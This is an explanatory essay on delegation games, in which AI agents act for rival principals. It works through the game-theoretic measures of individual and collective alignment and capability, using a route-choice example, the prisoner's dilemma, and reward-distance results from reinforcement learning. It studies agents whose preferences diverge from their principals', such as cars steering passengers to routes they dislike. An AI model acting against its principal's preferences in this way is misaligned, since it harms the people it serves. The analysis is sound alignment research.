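# How control failures and cooperation failures add up when AI agents act for different principals

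## Agents that act for rival principals: the game and the loss to be explained

A delegation game is a game-theoretic model in which several people or organisations, called principals, each hand a decision to an agent, and the agents' choices together determine what everyone gets. For example, two software assistants might settle a meeting time for two managers, or two self-driving cars might pick routes across the same town for their passengers. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) defined the model in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* and proposed ways to measure what goes wrong in it.

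Things can go wrong for the principals in two ways. In a control failure, an agent fails to serve its own principal, as when a car takes the motorway although its passenger wanted the coast road. In a cooperation failure, every agent serves its principal faithfully but the agents work badly together, as when two cars both pick the fastest road and get stuck in the same traffic jam. "Control" here means the degree to which an agent acts in line with its own principal's preferences, not the monitors, locks or off-switches that the word often refers to in writing on AI security.

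Real cases will often mix control failures and cooperation failures. Anyone deciding what to repair would want to know how much of the damage came from each, which first requires defining the damage.

### One set of choices, two sets of payoffs

Game theory describes a situation by listing the players, the strategies open to each, and a numerical payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. Each combination is called an outcome. A player may also use a mixed strategy, which assigns probabilities to the available strategies, and payoffs are then expected values. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. It is the standard prediction for self-interested players, but the result may not be good for any of them.

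A delegation game consists of the strategies, the agents' payoffs (written u) and the principals' payoffs (written û). Sourbut and colleagues call the strategies with the agents' payoffs the agent game, and the same strategies with the principals' payoffs the principal game. Only the agents choose strategies, so the agent game determines the outcome, and the principal game shows how good that outcome is for the principals. For a software agent, the payoff is a compact description of which outcomes the software steers towards, since an agent's payoff need not be a feeling or a stake in anything.

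If every agent's payoffs matched its principal's exactly, the two games would be the same, and ordinary game theory would be enough. A small example from the same paper shows the problem that arises when the payoffs differ.

### The route game

Two autonomous cars each choose between route A, the Autobahn, and route B, the beachfront road. Route A is worth 6 to a car and route B is worth 2. Congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 if both take A and by 2 if both take B. The passengers have their own preferences over the same journeys, which the proceedings version of *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) describes as "more idiosyncratic" than the cars'. In the table, AB means that car 1 takes the Autobahn and car 2 the beachfront road, and player 1's payoff comes first.

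| Outcome | Agents' payoffs (cars) | Principals' payoffs (passengers) |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| AB | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| BA | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| BB | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

If car 2 takes the Autobahn, car 1 gets a payoff of 3 from A and 2 from B. If car 2 takes the beachfront, car 1 gets 6 from A and 0 from B. Car 1 therefore does better on A whatever car 2 does, and because the cars' payoffs are symmetric, the same holds for car 2. So AA is the only equilibrium of the agent game, even when mixed strategies are allowed, because putting any probability on B lowers a car's expected payoff whatever the other car does.

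The passengers' payoffs are different. Passenger 1 likes the beachfront best when the other car is on the Autobahn, and likes sharing the Autobahn least. Passenger 2 wants the Autobahn without the other car on it. If the passengers had driven themselves, AA would not have been an equilibrium, because passenger 1 could have raised their payoff from 2 to 4 by switching to the beachfront. The principal game has two equilibria, BA and AB (own calculation). AB is an equilibrium only because of ties, since each passenger gets 3 there and would still get 3 after switching alone.

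We therefore have to keep the two games separate, using the cars' payoffs to predict the outcome and the passengers' payoffs to judge it. Predicting from the passengers' payoffs would give BA or perhaps AB, but the cars will drive to AA. Each car gets a respectable 3 there, while passenger 1 gets his worst outcome.

### Welfare, and the size of the loss

To measure how bad AA is for the passengers as a group, we need a single number for each outcome. Sourbut and colleagues use the average of the players' payoffs, which they call welfare, written w for the agents and ŵ for the principals. They say their concepts do not depend heavily on this choice. But averaging makes the substantive assumption that one passenger's 4 and another's 6 are on a common scale.

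Maximal welfare (w\*) is the highest average payoff that any single outcome gives the players. Mixing outcomes cannot raise it, because a mixture's welfare is a weighted average of the welfare of its pure outcomes. Ideal welfare (w+) is the average payoff if every player could have its favourite outcome at once, even if those outcomes are incompatible. Minimal welfare is the lowest average payoff of any outcome. Welfare regret is maximal welfare minus the welfare the players actually reach.

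| Outcome | Agents' welfare w | Principals' welfare ŵ | Principals' welfare regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| AB | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| BA | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

For the cars, maximal welfare is 4 and ideal welfare is 6. The gap reflects a conflict between them, since each car does best alone on the Autobahn and they cannot both be alone on it. (The paper gives these figures in a sentence about principals, but they belong to the agent game.) For the passengers, both figures are 5, because BA is the first choice of both. The passengers are rivals only in that each has a separate car, and the cars fail to reach the outcome both passengers want most.

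At the equilibrium AA the passengers' welfare is 2.5, out of a possible 5. The regret is therefore 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, which is the loss that a split into control and cooperation would have to account for. The paper's appendix lists the regret at AA as 5 because it uses the sum of the two passengers' payoffs instead of their average. Halving the appendix figures makes them consistent with the paper's definition of welfare.

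The passengers' loss of 2.5 can't be split by subtracting the cars' own regret at AA, which is 4 − 3 = 1, and counting that 1 as a cooperation failure and the other 1.5 as a control failure. The 1 is in units of car payoff and the 2.5 in units of passenger payoff, and nothing so far gives a conversion between them. The split also depends on how the cars would solve their congestion problem. AB and BA both give the cars their maximal welfare of 4, but the passengers lose 2 at AB and nothing at BA. Cooperation between the cars could therefore remove all of the loss or only a fifth of it, and the cars' welfare doesn't determine which.

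The passengers in this example would do better if each car chose by tossing a fair coin. All four outcomes would then be equally likely, and the passengers' welfare would average 3 (own calculation), compared with 2.5 when each car chooses perfectly by its own payoffs. Even in a game with four cells, agents that choose better by their own payoffs can leave their principals worse off.

### The prisoner's dilemma

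The route game has both control and cooperation problems. The usual example of a cooperation problem on its own is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Here each agent has the same payoffs as its principal, so no control failure is possible as long as the agents choose well.

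Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does (5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if the other defects), so the only equilibrium is mutual defection, with welfare 1. Mutual cooperation has the maximum welfare, 3, and the outcomes with a single defector have 2.5. The regret is therefore 2, all of it from cooperation failure. The equilibrium is the worst of the four outcomes for the group. In the route game it was not the worst, because BB was worse for the passengers than AA.

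Even when every agent is faithful and competent, there is no useful upper limit on how much their principals can lose. Sourbut and colleagues show this with a prisoner's dilemma that contains an adjustable number x. They measure the regret as a share of the span between ideal welfare, the average if every player got its own best outcome, and the average if every player got its own worst. At the only equilibrium this share is 1 − x, and x can be arbitrarily small. In the version with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the share is 2 out of 5, or 40% (own calculation). In the opposite pure case, with one principal and one agent, there is nobody to cooperate with, so any loss comes from a control failure.

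### Where the distinction came from

The two-way division is older than the measures. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) distinguished "vertical" coordination, between a human principal and a machine meant to serve them, from "horizontal" coordination, between two or more principals whose preferences all count. They wanted to define a research field for the horizontal kind and left the alignment of a machine with its user largely outside it. Their prisoner's dilemma uses different payoffs (1 each for cooperating, 0 each for defecting, 1.5 and −0.5 when only one defects) but has the same one-shot equilibrium.

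When alignment succeeds, the human and the machine have a pure common interest, which Dafoe and colleagues treat as an edge case among cooperation problems. On that view, vertical and horizontal failures are more like the same kind of problem in two places than two separate causes of loss. That is at least a reason not to assume that their losses simply add.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, sorted delegation by the number of human stakeholders and the number of AI systems, from single/single to multi/multi, and observed that technical safety research had concentrated on single/single. They doubted that delegation would stay single/single, because once one party can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share of control, its creators may disagree over its use and will have reason to sell copies, and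 other research groups will try to reproduce it. A delegation game, as the term is used here, is a multi/multi case with as many AI systems as human stakeholders.

Critch and Krueger did not claim to know whether people would coordinate well enough by ordinary means. They cited the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which banned the production of ozone-damaging chemicals 14 years after scientists discovered the damage, as a hopeful example. They also cited the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a failure, which they attributed to competing parties' trading algorithms. They use "control" to mean the human ability to keep or regain command of a situation, for instance by shutting a system down, which differs from its meaning in delegation games.

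Neither work quantified the distinction. An open question on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI alignment, concerned one part of that task, measuring how aligned the players in a game are. Players seem as unaligned as they can be in a constant-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and perfectly aligned in a game with identical payoffs. The question was what number to assign to games in between, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and whether a table of payoffs contains enough information to determine it.

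### Four measures and the assumptions behind them

Sourbut and colleagues divide control and cooperation once more, into alignment (do the players have similar preferences?) and capabilities (how good are the players at satisfying them?). In the route game, car 1 may take the Autobahn against its passenger's taste because its preferences differ from the passenger's, while car 2 may take the beachfront merely because it miscalculates. Two cars may end in a jam because they cannot plan together, or because each is after the same empty road. That gives four measures:

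- Individual alignment scores, from 0 to 1, how similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's.
- Individual capability is one minus the fraction of attainable payoff that an agent misses, given what the others do.
- Collective alignment scores how similar the players' preferences are to the preferences of the group as a whole.
- Collective capability is the share of the gap between the worst equilibrium and maximal welfare that the agents manage to close.

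The underlying model is deliberately simple. Each principal has exactly one agent and each agent exactly one principal, which excludes a company with a hundred agents or an assistant that serves a whole family. Delegation is complete, so a principal cannot take over from its agent. Sourbut and colleagues list relaxing both restrictions as future work. They use games in strategic form, where each agent picks a strategy once and the chosen strategies determine the payoffs.

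Sourbut and colleagues also take each agent's preferences as given. They don't ask how a principal would pick an agent depending on which agents its rivals pick, a question economists study as strategic delegation. In that setting, a principal might well want an agent whose preferences differ from its own, such as a stubborn negotiator.

The set of principals and agents is also fixed, so average and total payoff rank outcomes identically. The two rankings could differ if the agents' actions could change the number of principals.

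The strongest assumption is probably that the payoffs of both principals and agents are known, even for outcomes that never occur. Sourbut and colleagues acknowledge that full knowledge of the game will rarely be available in practice. Knowing what each principal prefers is also not enough, because regret depends on the scale of their payoffs. Multiplying passenger 2's payoffs by ten leaves his preferences unchanged, including which gambles he would accept. The cars still drive to AA, but the passengers' regret there rises from 2.5 to 16 (own calculation).

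## Measuring control: an agent's preferences and its competence

Individual alignment (IA) is a score for an agent's preferences, and individual capability (IC) is a score for its competence. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the two scores can vary independently, meaning that any value of one can occur with any value of the other in some game.

### Putting payoffs on a common scale

Different payoffs can describe the same preferences, as when passenger 2's payoffs are multiplied by ten, so subtracting the car's payoffs from the passenger's would not show how much the two disagree. By a standard result in economics, two sets of payoffs describe the same preferences over gambles exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

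So before comparing a principal's payoffs with an agent's, we have to remove everything that doesn't affect preferences. Sourbut and colleagues do this in steps and then measure the gap that remains:

1. Subtract a shift, c, from every payoff in the list. The shift has to move with the payoffs, so that adding 5 to every payoff raises c by 5 and doubling every payoff doubles c. The mean behaves this way, and so does the midpoint between the highest and the lowest payoff.
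2. Divide the shifted payoffs by their norm, m. A norm measures the overall size of a list of numbers, for example by its largest absolute value or by the square root of its sum of squares. After the division the list has size 1.
3. Do the same to the other player's payoffs, subtract one standardised list from the other, and take the norm of the difference. This is the distance between the two sets of preferences.
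4. Set IA to 1 minus half the distance.

In symbols, with u_ν for the agent's standardised payoffs and û_ν for the principal's:

u_ν = (u − c) / m(u − c), and IA = 1 − ½ · m(û_ν − u_ν)

The standardised lists are identical exactly when the preferences are identical. An IA of 1 therefore means that the agent would make the same choice as its principal between any two gambles. Two lists of size 1 are at most 2 apart, so the score stays between 0 and 1.

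If a player is indifferent between all outcomes, the shifted list is all zeros. Rescaling it would mean dividing by zero, so the definition leaves it as it is. An indifferent passenger therefore scores exactly ½ with any car that has preferences (own calculation), even though nothing the car does can make him worse off.

Standardising also discards the strength of a principal's preferences. We want this when comparing one principal with one agent, but strength matters when we average several principals' payoffs.

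### The route game, scored two ways

In their worked example, Sourbut and colleagues subtract each list's midpoint and use the maximum norm, which is the largest absolute value in the list. Car 1's payoffs run from 0 to 6, so we subtract 3 and divide by 3. Passenger 1's run from 2 to 4, so we subtract 3 and divide by 1.

| Standardised payoffs | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 0 | 1 | −1/3 | −1 |
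| Passenger 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car 2 | 0 | −1/3 | 1 | −1 |
| Passenger 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Car 1 and passenger 1 differ most at BA, by 4/3, so their IA is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. Car 2 and passenger 2 differ only at AB, by 1/3, so theirs is 5/6.

The paper's appendix arrives at these scores but misprints the shift as half the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs, (max − min)/2. The midpoint is half their sum, (max + min)/2. Both formulas give 3 for the three players whose payoffs run from 0 to 6. For passenger 1, the printed formula gives 1, and his score would be 1/6 (own calculation). The printed formula also fails the requirement in step 1, because adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change its result.

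The experiments use the mean as the shift and the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares. Subtracting car 1's mean of 2.75 leaves 0.25, 3.25, −0.75 and −2.75, with a norm of 4.33. Subtracting passenger 1's mean of 3 leaves −1, 0, 1 and 0, with a norm of 1.41. After each list is divided by its norm, the two are 1.53 apart, so IA is about 0.24. For car 2 and its passenger, the distance is 0.20 and IA is about 0.90 (own calculations).

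Car 2 is the well-aligned one in both versions. In the Euclidean version, the distance is √(2 − 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two players' payoffs across the outcomes, so IA = 1 − √((1 − ρ)/2). A correlation of 0.5 gives an IA of 0.5, but a correlation of zero still gives 0.29. Car 1's IA of 0.24 corresponds to a correlation of −0.16, so the car is slightly worse aligned with passenger 1 than if their payoffs were unrelated, not "a quarter aligned". IA also rises steeply as the correlation approaches 1, and car 2's 0.90 corresponds to a correlation of 0.98.

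### Why the kind of norm matters

Sourbut and colleagues want an IA of 0 to mean that agent and principal have exactly opposite preferences. One direction is easy to show. If their preferences are opposite, their standardised lists are the same except that every sign is flipped, and two such lists of size 1 are always exactly 2 apart.

The converse fails for the maximum norm. With that norm and the midpoint shift, each player's favourite outcome gets 1 and their least favourite gets −1. If the car's favourite is the passenger's least favourite, the distance is 2 and IA is 0, whatever their preferences over the other outcomes. Suppose passenger 1 valued AA at 5, BA at 4, BB at 1 and AB at 0. He would rank three of the four outcomes in the same order as car 1, but IA would still be 0. With the Euclidean norm, it would be 0.21 (own calculations).

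A strictly convex norm rules this out. In such a norm, the average of two different lists of size 1 always has size less than 1. Suppose x and y have size 1 and are 2 apart. The average of x and −y is half of x − y, so it has size 1. Then x and −y must be the same list, so y is the mirror image of x. The Euclidean norm is strictly convex, but the maximum norm is not. Sourbut and colleagues acknowledge this and chose the maximum norm for the worked example only because it gives cleaner numbers.

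We have to use the same norm to standardise payoffs and to measure the distance between them. Suppose we standardise with the maximum norm but measure distance with the Euclidean norm, and a principal's standardised payoffs over three outcomes are (−1, 0, 1). The exact opposite, (1, 0, −1), is 2.83 away, while (1, 1, −1) is 3 away. A player whose preferences are only partly opposed to the principal's would then count as more misaligned than one whose preferences are exactly opposed.

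### Which outcomes count

Both versions give all four outcomes equal weight, including BB, which no sensible pair of cars would choose. A norm can also give some outcomes more weight than others, and these weights can strongly affect car 1's IA. It is 0 if only AB and BA count, because car 1 and passenger 1 then have opposite preferences, and 1 if only AA and AB count, because they then agree perfectly (own calculation). This is a worst case, since counting only two outcomes always gives an IA of 0 or 1 unless somebody is indifferent, but it shows that the weights are a substantive choice.

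Sourbut and colleagues decided against weighting each outcome by how likely it is to happen. With that weighting, IA would depend on the correlation between the payoffs that principal and agent actually receive in play, which is a natural thing to care about. But which outcomes happen depends on how capable the agents are, so the measure would no longer separate alignment from capability. It would also miss any disagreement between players about outcomes that never occur.

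In the route game, the cars always drive to AA, so weighting outcomes by how often they occur would put all the weight on AA. There is nothing to disagree about within a single outcome, so every standardised list would become zero and both cars would get a perfect alignment score of 1 (own calculation), even though passenger 1 ends up at the outcome he likes least. Sourbut and colleagues therefore assume that every outcome has some weight, though this doesn't settle how much.

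### What a distance between preferences guarantees

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, had already faced the problem of comparing preferences. They often have to learn the reward function from human data, and then want to know how far it is from what the user intended. They usually checked this by training a system on the learned reward and watching what it did.

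Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that this check can't separate a bad reward function from bad training, or an alignment failure from a capability failure. Good behaviour can also mislead. If a user prefers A to B to C and the system has learned to prefer A to C to B, it will choose A, as the user would, and the error will only show when A is unavailable and it chooses C over B.

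Their alternative, EPIC, compares the reward functions directly. It first removes "potential shaping", which rewards an agent for reaching a state and effectively takes the reward back when the agent leaves, so it never changes which behaviour is best. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two reward functions over a chosen distribution of situations and converts it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The Euclidean version of 1 − IA has the same formula.

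Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret. Suppose one system is optimal for the true reward and another is optimal for the learned one. By the true reward, the second falls short of the first by at most

16 · K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward function. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. K is larger the more thinly the chosen spread covers the situations that the two systems will meet. The guarantee extends to environments that nobody has tested, which watching the system's behaviour can't offer. It only works in one direction, though, since a large EPIC distance doesn't imply a large loss.

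Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) showed in *STARC* that this guarantee limits the loss only relative to the size of the reward function, which can contain huge numbers even when every possible behaviour earns nearly the same total. A system could then suffer almost the largest possible loss and still satisfy the bound. They also showed that some pairs of reward functions rank all behaviours identically in every environment but still have an EPIC distance above zero.

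The STARC paper proposed a family of distances between reward functions, also called STARC, that bound the worst-case loss from above and below. If a system switches to a behaviour that is at least as good by the learned reward, the switch lowers the total true reward by at most a constant times the STARC distance times the range between the best and worst totals that any behaviour could earn. Some switch of this kind also lowers it by at least another constant times the same product. So a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance with both properties can differ from a STARC distance only by bounded factors, although the result does not show that these factors are small.

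Gleave and colleagues had argued that no distance between reward functions could guarantee a minimum loss in arbitrary environments, because no loss is possible in an environment where the system's actions make no difference. STARC distances avoid this objection because they depend on the environment, and in an environment like that the distance between any two reward functions is zero.

Skalse and colleagues tested 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. EPIC's correlation with actual regret was 0.778, compared with 0.856 for a STARC distance with the same Euclidean norm. When they kept EPIC's first step but replaced the Euclidean norms with two forms of the maximum norm, the correlation fell to 0.052, so the norm can matter more than the choice between EPIC and STARC. They call these experiments indicative rather than conclusive. Their proofs cover only finite environments,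 and they leave settings with several agents to future work.

IA has a weakness similar to EPIC's when there are several agents, because each agent controls only part of the outcome. Suppose passenger 1 had car 1's payoffs, plus 10 whenever car 2 takes the beachfront. Car 1 can't affect where car 2 goes, so it always makes the choice passenger 1 would have made, but the IA between car 1 and passenger 1 is only 0.49 (own calculation).

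The opposite case, in which IA is high but the agent chooses badly for its principal, is more worrying. Suppose passenger 1 always wants car 1 on the road it doesn't prefer, so his payoff is what the car would have got on the other road. Suppose also that he and car 1 each get an extra 100 whenever car 2 takes the beachfront. IA is then 0.96, yet car 1 makes the worse choice for him every time (own calculation). Their large shared interest in car 2's route outweighs their disagreement about car 1's route, which is all car 1 decides.

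The actual route game has a milder version of this. Car 2 scores 0.90 rather than 1, but its choice is never worse for passenger 2 than the alternative, wherever car 1 goes. IA probably can't predict what one agent does alone. The shared interest in car 2's route is real, and cars that could make a deal might act on it. But a passenger who is told only that his car scores 0.96 should not conclude that it will take the road he wants.

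### Scoring competence

An agent can also fail its principal by being bad at getting what it prefers. Sourbut and colleagues measure this by holding the other players' strategies fixed and comparing the agent's payoff with the best and worst payoffs it could have got against them:

ε = (best − achieved) / (best − worst)

A strategy is an ε-best response if it misses at most a fraction ε of the attainable payoff. The paper at one point describes ε as the fraction the agent achieves, but its formula makes it the fraction missed. IC is 1 − ε for the smallest ε that the agent's strategy satisfies. If every player plays an ε-best response to the others, each with its own ε, their strategies form an ε-equilibrium. When every ε is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and when every ε is 1, any combination of strategies is an ε-equilibrium.

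Suppose car 2 picks its road by tossing a coin and car 1 takes the Autobahn with probability 0.8. Car 1 would average 4.5 on the Autobahn and 1 on the beachfront, so its strategy gets 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.8. That is 0.7 below its best option, out of a gap of 3.5 between best and worst, so its ε is 0.2 and its IC is 0.8. Car 2 would average 3.6 on the Autobahn and 1.6 on the beachfront. Its coin toss gets 2.6, which is 1 below its best option out of a gap of 2, so its ε is 0.5. Together the two strategies are an ε-equilibrium with ε = (0.2, 0.5) (own calculations).

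With only two roads, ε is the probability of taking the worse one, so car 1 would have an IC of 0.8 whatever car 2 did. But car 1's mistakes lose it 0.2 on average when car 2 is on the Autobahn and 1.2 when car 2 is on the beachfront. IC depends on the share of the possible loss that the agent incurs, not on how large that possible loss is. A higher IC also doesn't always mean a better result. Two cars that each take the Autobahn with probability 0.8 get 3.2 each on average, more than the 3 they get from perfect play. This conflict between competence and cooperation complicates any attempt to divide the loss between control failures and cooperation failures.

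Economists often model imperfect choice with a softmax rule, in which an agent picks each option with a probability that grows exponentially with its payoff. A softmax car with a sensitivity of 1 would take the Autobahn 73% of the time when car 2 is also there, since the Autobahn is then worth 3 and the beachfront 2. It would do so 99.8% of the time when car 2 is on the beachfront, since the payoffs are then 6 and 0. The same rule therefore gives an IC of 0.73 in one situation and 0.998 in the other (own calculation).

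Softmax predicts exactly how often an agent errs, but it assumes one explanation of the errors, and its predictions change if we double all the payoffs. IC doesn't depend on why an agent errs and doesn't change when payoffs are rescaled, but it predicts less, because many different strategies are compatible with a given ε.

Two simpler measures would be the number of strategies an agent has and the amount of computation it can do. Sourbut and colleagues reject the first because having fewer options can be an advantage. In the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver who visibly can't swerve will make the other swerve. They leave out time and memory because they want a measure that doesn't depend on such constraints. This seems right for a principal, since a passenger cares about the route, not how much computation went into choosing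 it.

I think the definition still has two problems. The first is that IC depends on the worst available option. If car 2 is on the Autobahn and car 1 takes the beachfront, car 1 gets 2 instead of 3 and has an IC of 0, because it picked the worse of two roads. If car 1 could also drive into the sea, with a payoff of −97, the beachfront would be only 1 below the best payoff in a range of 100. The same choice would then give an IC of 0.99 (own calculation), although the car would be no more competent.

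The other is that IC judges an agent only against what the others actually do. Sourbut and colleagues took their idea of capability from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many situations. But a car whose steering has jammed towards the Autobahn has an IC of 1, since the Autobahn is always the better road for it. To tell it from a competent car, we would have to see it in a game where the best choice varies.

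### When one principal should delegate

A principal can't tell from IA and IC alone whether a competent agent with somewhat different preferences is worth having. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, address that question for a single principal who is unsure about both the agent's beliefs and its values. They consider the agent's accuracy (how good its beliefs are), its alignment, and its reach (which decisions it gets to make). Accuracy covers only part of what IC measures, since an agent can also reason badly from true beliefs. They rule out such bad reasoning by assuming that principal and agent both maximise expected payoff.

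A principal should be willing to hand any decision to an agent that shares her payoffs only if she trusts its estimates completely. This means that if she learns the agent expects something to be worth at least a given amount, she must come to expect that too. When the agent's payoffs may differ from hers, the condition is stricter. Whenever she strictly prefers one option to another after learning the agent's beliefs and values, the agent must strictly prefer it too.

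Car 2 fails this test even though it never harms passenger 2 in the route game. Suppose car 2 could choose between AB for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of AA and a 10% chance of BB. Passenger 2 gets 3 from AB and 2.7 from the gamble, but car 2 gets 2 from AB and 2.7 from the gamble, so it gambles (own calculation). For any gap in IA, however small, some choice like this exists.

A principal who delegates only some decisions can accept much more disagreement. In one of their examples, she thinks rain is 50% likely and knows that the agent will say 60% if it is going to rain and 40% if it isn't. Someone will offer a bet that costs x and pays 1 if it rains. Whatever x is, she does at least as well by letting the agent decide as by deciding without its estimate. She should therefore delegate, even though the agent will turn down some bets that she would take if she heard its estimate.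 For example, if x is 0.9 and the agent's estimate is 60%, the agent turns down the bet, but hearing that estimate would make her certain of rain and she would take it.

Herrmann and colleagues propose a score for comparing imperfect agents that decide whether to accept gambles. The score adds up the losses from accepting bad gambles and refusing good ones, so lower is better. If the principal and the agent face the same gambles, comparing these losses is equivalent to comparing expected payoffs. If they face different gambles, the score also subtracts the gains from winning gambles that the agent accepted.

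This second score wrongly counts a refused win against the agent twice, by leaving its payoff out of the gains and adding it to the losses. For example, accepting a coin toss that wins 6 or loses 10 loses 2 on average. But accepting scores 2 and refusing scores 3, so the method recommends accepting because the lower score is better (own calculation). Expected payoff is a safer guide, and using it changes the results of their examples.

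In the first example, Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. Bob knows one value that isn't in the box, but he overvalues opening by 4 half the time and undervalues it by 3 the other half. Alice earns 2 on average by always opening. If Bob decides for her, she earns 1.92 on average, compared with 2.33 if he had no bias. If he had the bias but not the extra information, she would earn 1 (own calculations). Bob's bias therefore lowers Alice's average payoff by about 0.4 if he is well informed and by 1 if he isn't, so the loss from misalignment depends on how well informed the agent is.

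The published scores also imply that Alice should open the box herself, but they make the margin look much larger than 0.08.

The paper's second example wrongly concludes that Alice should hire Bob. The box holds −400, 25, 100 or 225, and without him she would leave it shut. Bob can again rule out one value, but he charges $50 and values each sum by the square root of its size, with a minus sign for losses. His decisions are worth only about $10 or $23 to her before the fee, depending on what he does when he is indifferent. If he valued every sum exactly as she does, they would still be worth only about $29 (own calculations).

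The example about reach still holds. Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice can open only three kinds of box, while Bob can open those and two more that always pay. Alice averages 0.67 per box and Bob 1.9 (own calculation), so she should delegate to him even if he takes a moderate fee. An agent with worse values than the principal can still be worth using if it has access to better decisions. Reach can also hurt the principal if it exposes her to worse decisions than she would otherwise face.

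A delegation game can't represent reach, because the agent's strategies are the only ones there are. It does include other agents, which Herrmann and colleagues leave out. Suppose passenger 1 applies their question to the route game with car 2 on the Autobahn. His car gets him a payoff of 2, tossing a coin would get him 3, and driving himself would get him 4, so he should clearly drive himself. If he does, passenger 2's payoff rises from 3 to 6, so most of the benefit of fixing control over car 1 goes to passenger 2.

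## Collective alignment and the weight each principal receives

IA compares an agent with its own principal. Agents can also disagree with one another, which limits how much they can achieve by cooperating. Collective alignment (CA) measures how far the members of a group want the same things. Sourbut and colleagues define it for agents, but the same formula also applies to principals.

### Comparing each player with the group

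The formula compares each player with an imaginary player whose only aim is the welfare of the whole group:

1. Shift each player's payoffs by c, as for IA, and record their magnitude m, which is the norm of the shifted list.
2. For each outcome, add up the players' shifted payoffs and divide by the sum of their magnitudes. The result, μ, represents the preferences of the group.
3. Measure the distance between each player's standardised payoffs and μ.
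4. Average these distances, weighting each player by its magnitude, and subtract the average from 1.

In symbols:

μ = Σ(uⁱ − cⁱ) / Σmⁱ, and CA = 1 − Σ (mⁱ / Σm) · m(μ − uⁱ_ν)

The weights make a player's disagreement with the group count for more if its preferences are stronger. μ is welfare multiplied by a positive number plus a constant, so it ranks all outcomes and gambles as welfare does. Sourbut and colleagues don't rescale μ to size 1 because the unscaled version gives a tighter bound later. If two players of equal magnitude have exactly opposite preferences, their payoffs cancel and μ is zero everywhere. Each player is then at distance 1 from the group, so CA is 0.

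In the route game, with the midpoint shift and the maximum norm, the group's preferences are:

| μ | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1 |
| Passengers | −1/4 | 0 | 1 | −3/4 |

Both cars have magnitude 3, so their μ is the simple average of their standardised payoffs. Each car differs most from the group at AB and BA, by 2/3, so their CA is 1/3. The passengers have magnitudes 1 and 3, so passenger 2 counts three times as much as passenger 1. Passenger 1 differs from the group by 3/4 and passenger 2 by 1/4. The weighted average of these differences is 1/4 × 3/4 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 0.375, so the passengers' CA is 0.625 (own calculation). With the Euclidean norm and the mean, the cars' CA is 0.35 and the passengers' CA is still 0.625 (own calculations).

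With two players, CA simplifies to 1 − 2p(1 − p)D (own derivation), where D is the distance between their standardised payoffs and p is one player's share of the total magnitude. When the magnitudes are equal, this becomes 1 − D/2, which is the formula for IA.

This gives one answer to the Alignment Forum question about games between pure conflict and pure common interest. A constant-sum game scores 0 and a game with identical payoffs scores 1. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 scores 0.08 with the Euclidean norm (own calculation). This is surprisingly close to pure conflict, since both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The score is low because they disagree completely about the two outcomes with a single defector, where the payoffs differ most.

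CA always lies between 0 and 1 with two players or with the Euclidean norm. With the maximum norm and three players, it can be negative. Suppose there are three outcomes, and each of three players gets −1 from a different one and 1 from the other two. Each player is then 4/3 away from the group, so CA is −1/3 (own calculation).

### What collective alignment limits

CA limits the gap between ideal and maximal welfare. Sourbut and colleagues prove that

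w+ − w\* ≤ K · Σm · (1 − CA) / n

where n is the number of players. K is a constant that depends on the norm. Two standardised lists can differ at any one outcome by at most K times the distance between them. K is 1 for both the maximum norm and the Euclidean norm.

Ideal welfare is the average of the payoffs each player gets from its own favourite outcome. Replacing each player's standardised payoff at that outcome with the group's μ at the same outcome lowers it by at most K times the player's distance from the group. Replacing that μ with μ at the group's best outcome cannot lower the value further, and the average is then maximal welfare. Ideal welfare therefore exceeds maximal welfare by at most the average, over players, of K times each player's distance times its magnitude. By the definition of CA, this is the right-hand side of the bound.

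For the cars, the bound is 6 × (2/3) / 2 = 2, which equals the true gap of 6 − 4 = 2 because each car's disagreement with the group is greatest at its favourite outcome. With the Euclidean norm, the bound would be 2.83. For the passengers, the bound is 4 × 0.375 / 2 = 0.75, but the true gap is 0 because BA is the favourite of both (own calculations). The passengers disagree with the group only about AA and BB, which affect neither the ideal nor the maximum.

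A CA of 1 therefore guarantees that maximal welfare equals ideal welfare, but the reverse isn't true. If we had asked passengers 1 and 2 only for their favourite outcomes, we would have called them perfectly aligned.

### Similar preferences can still lead to a bad equilibrium

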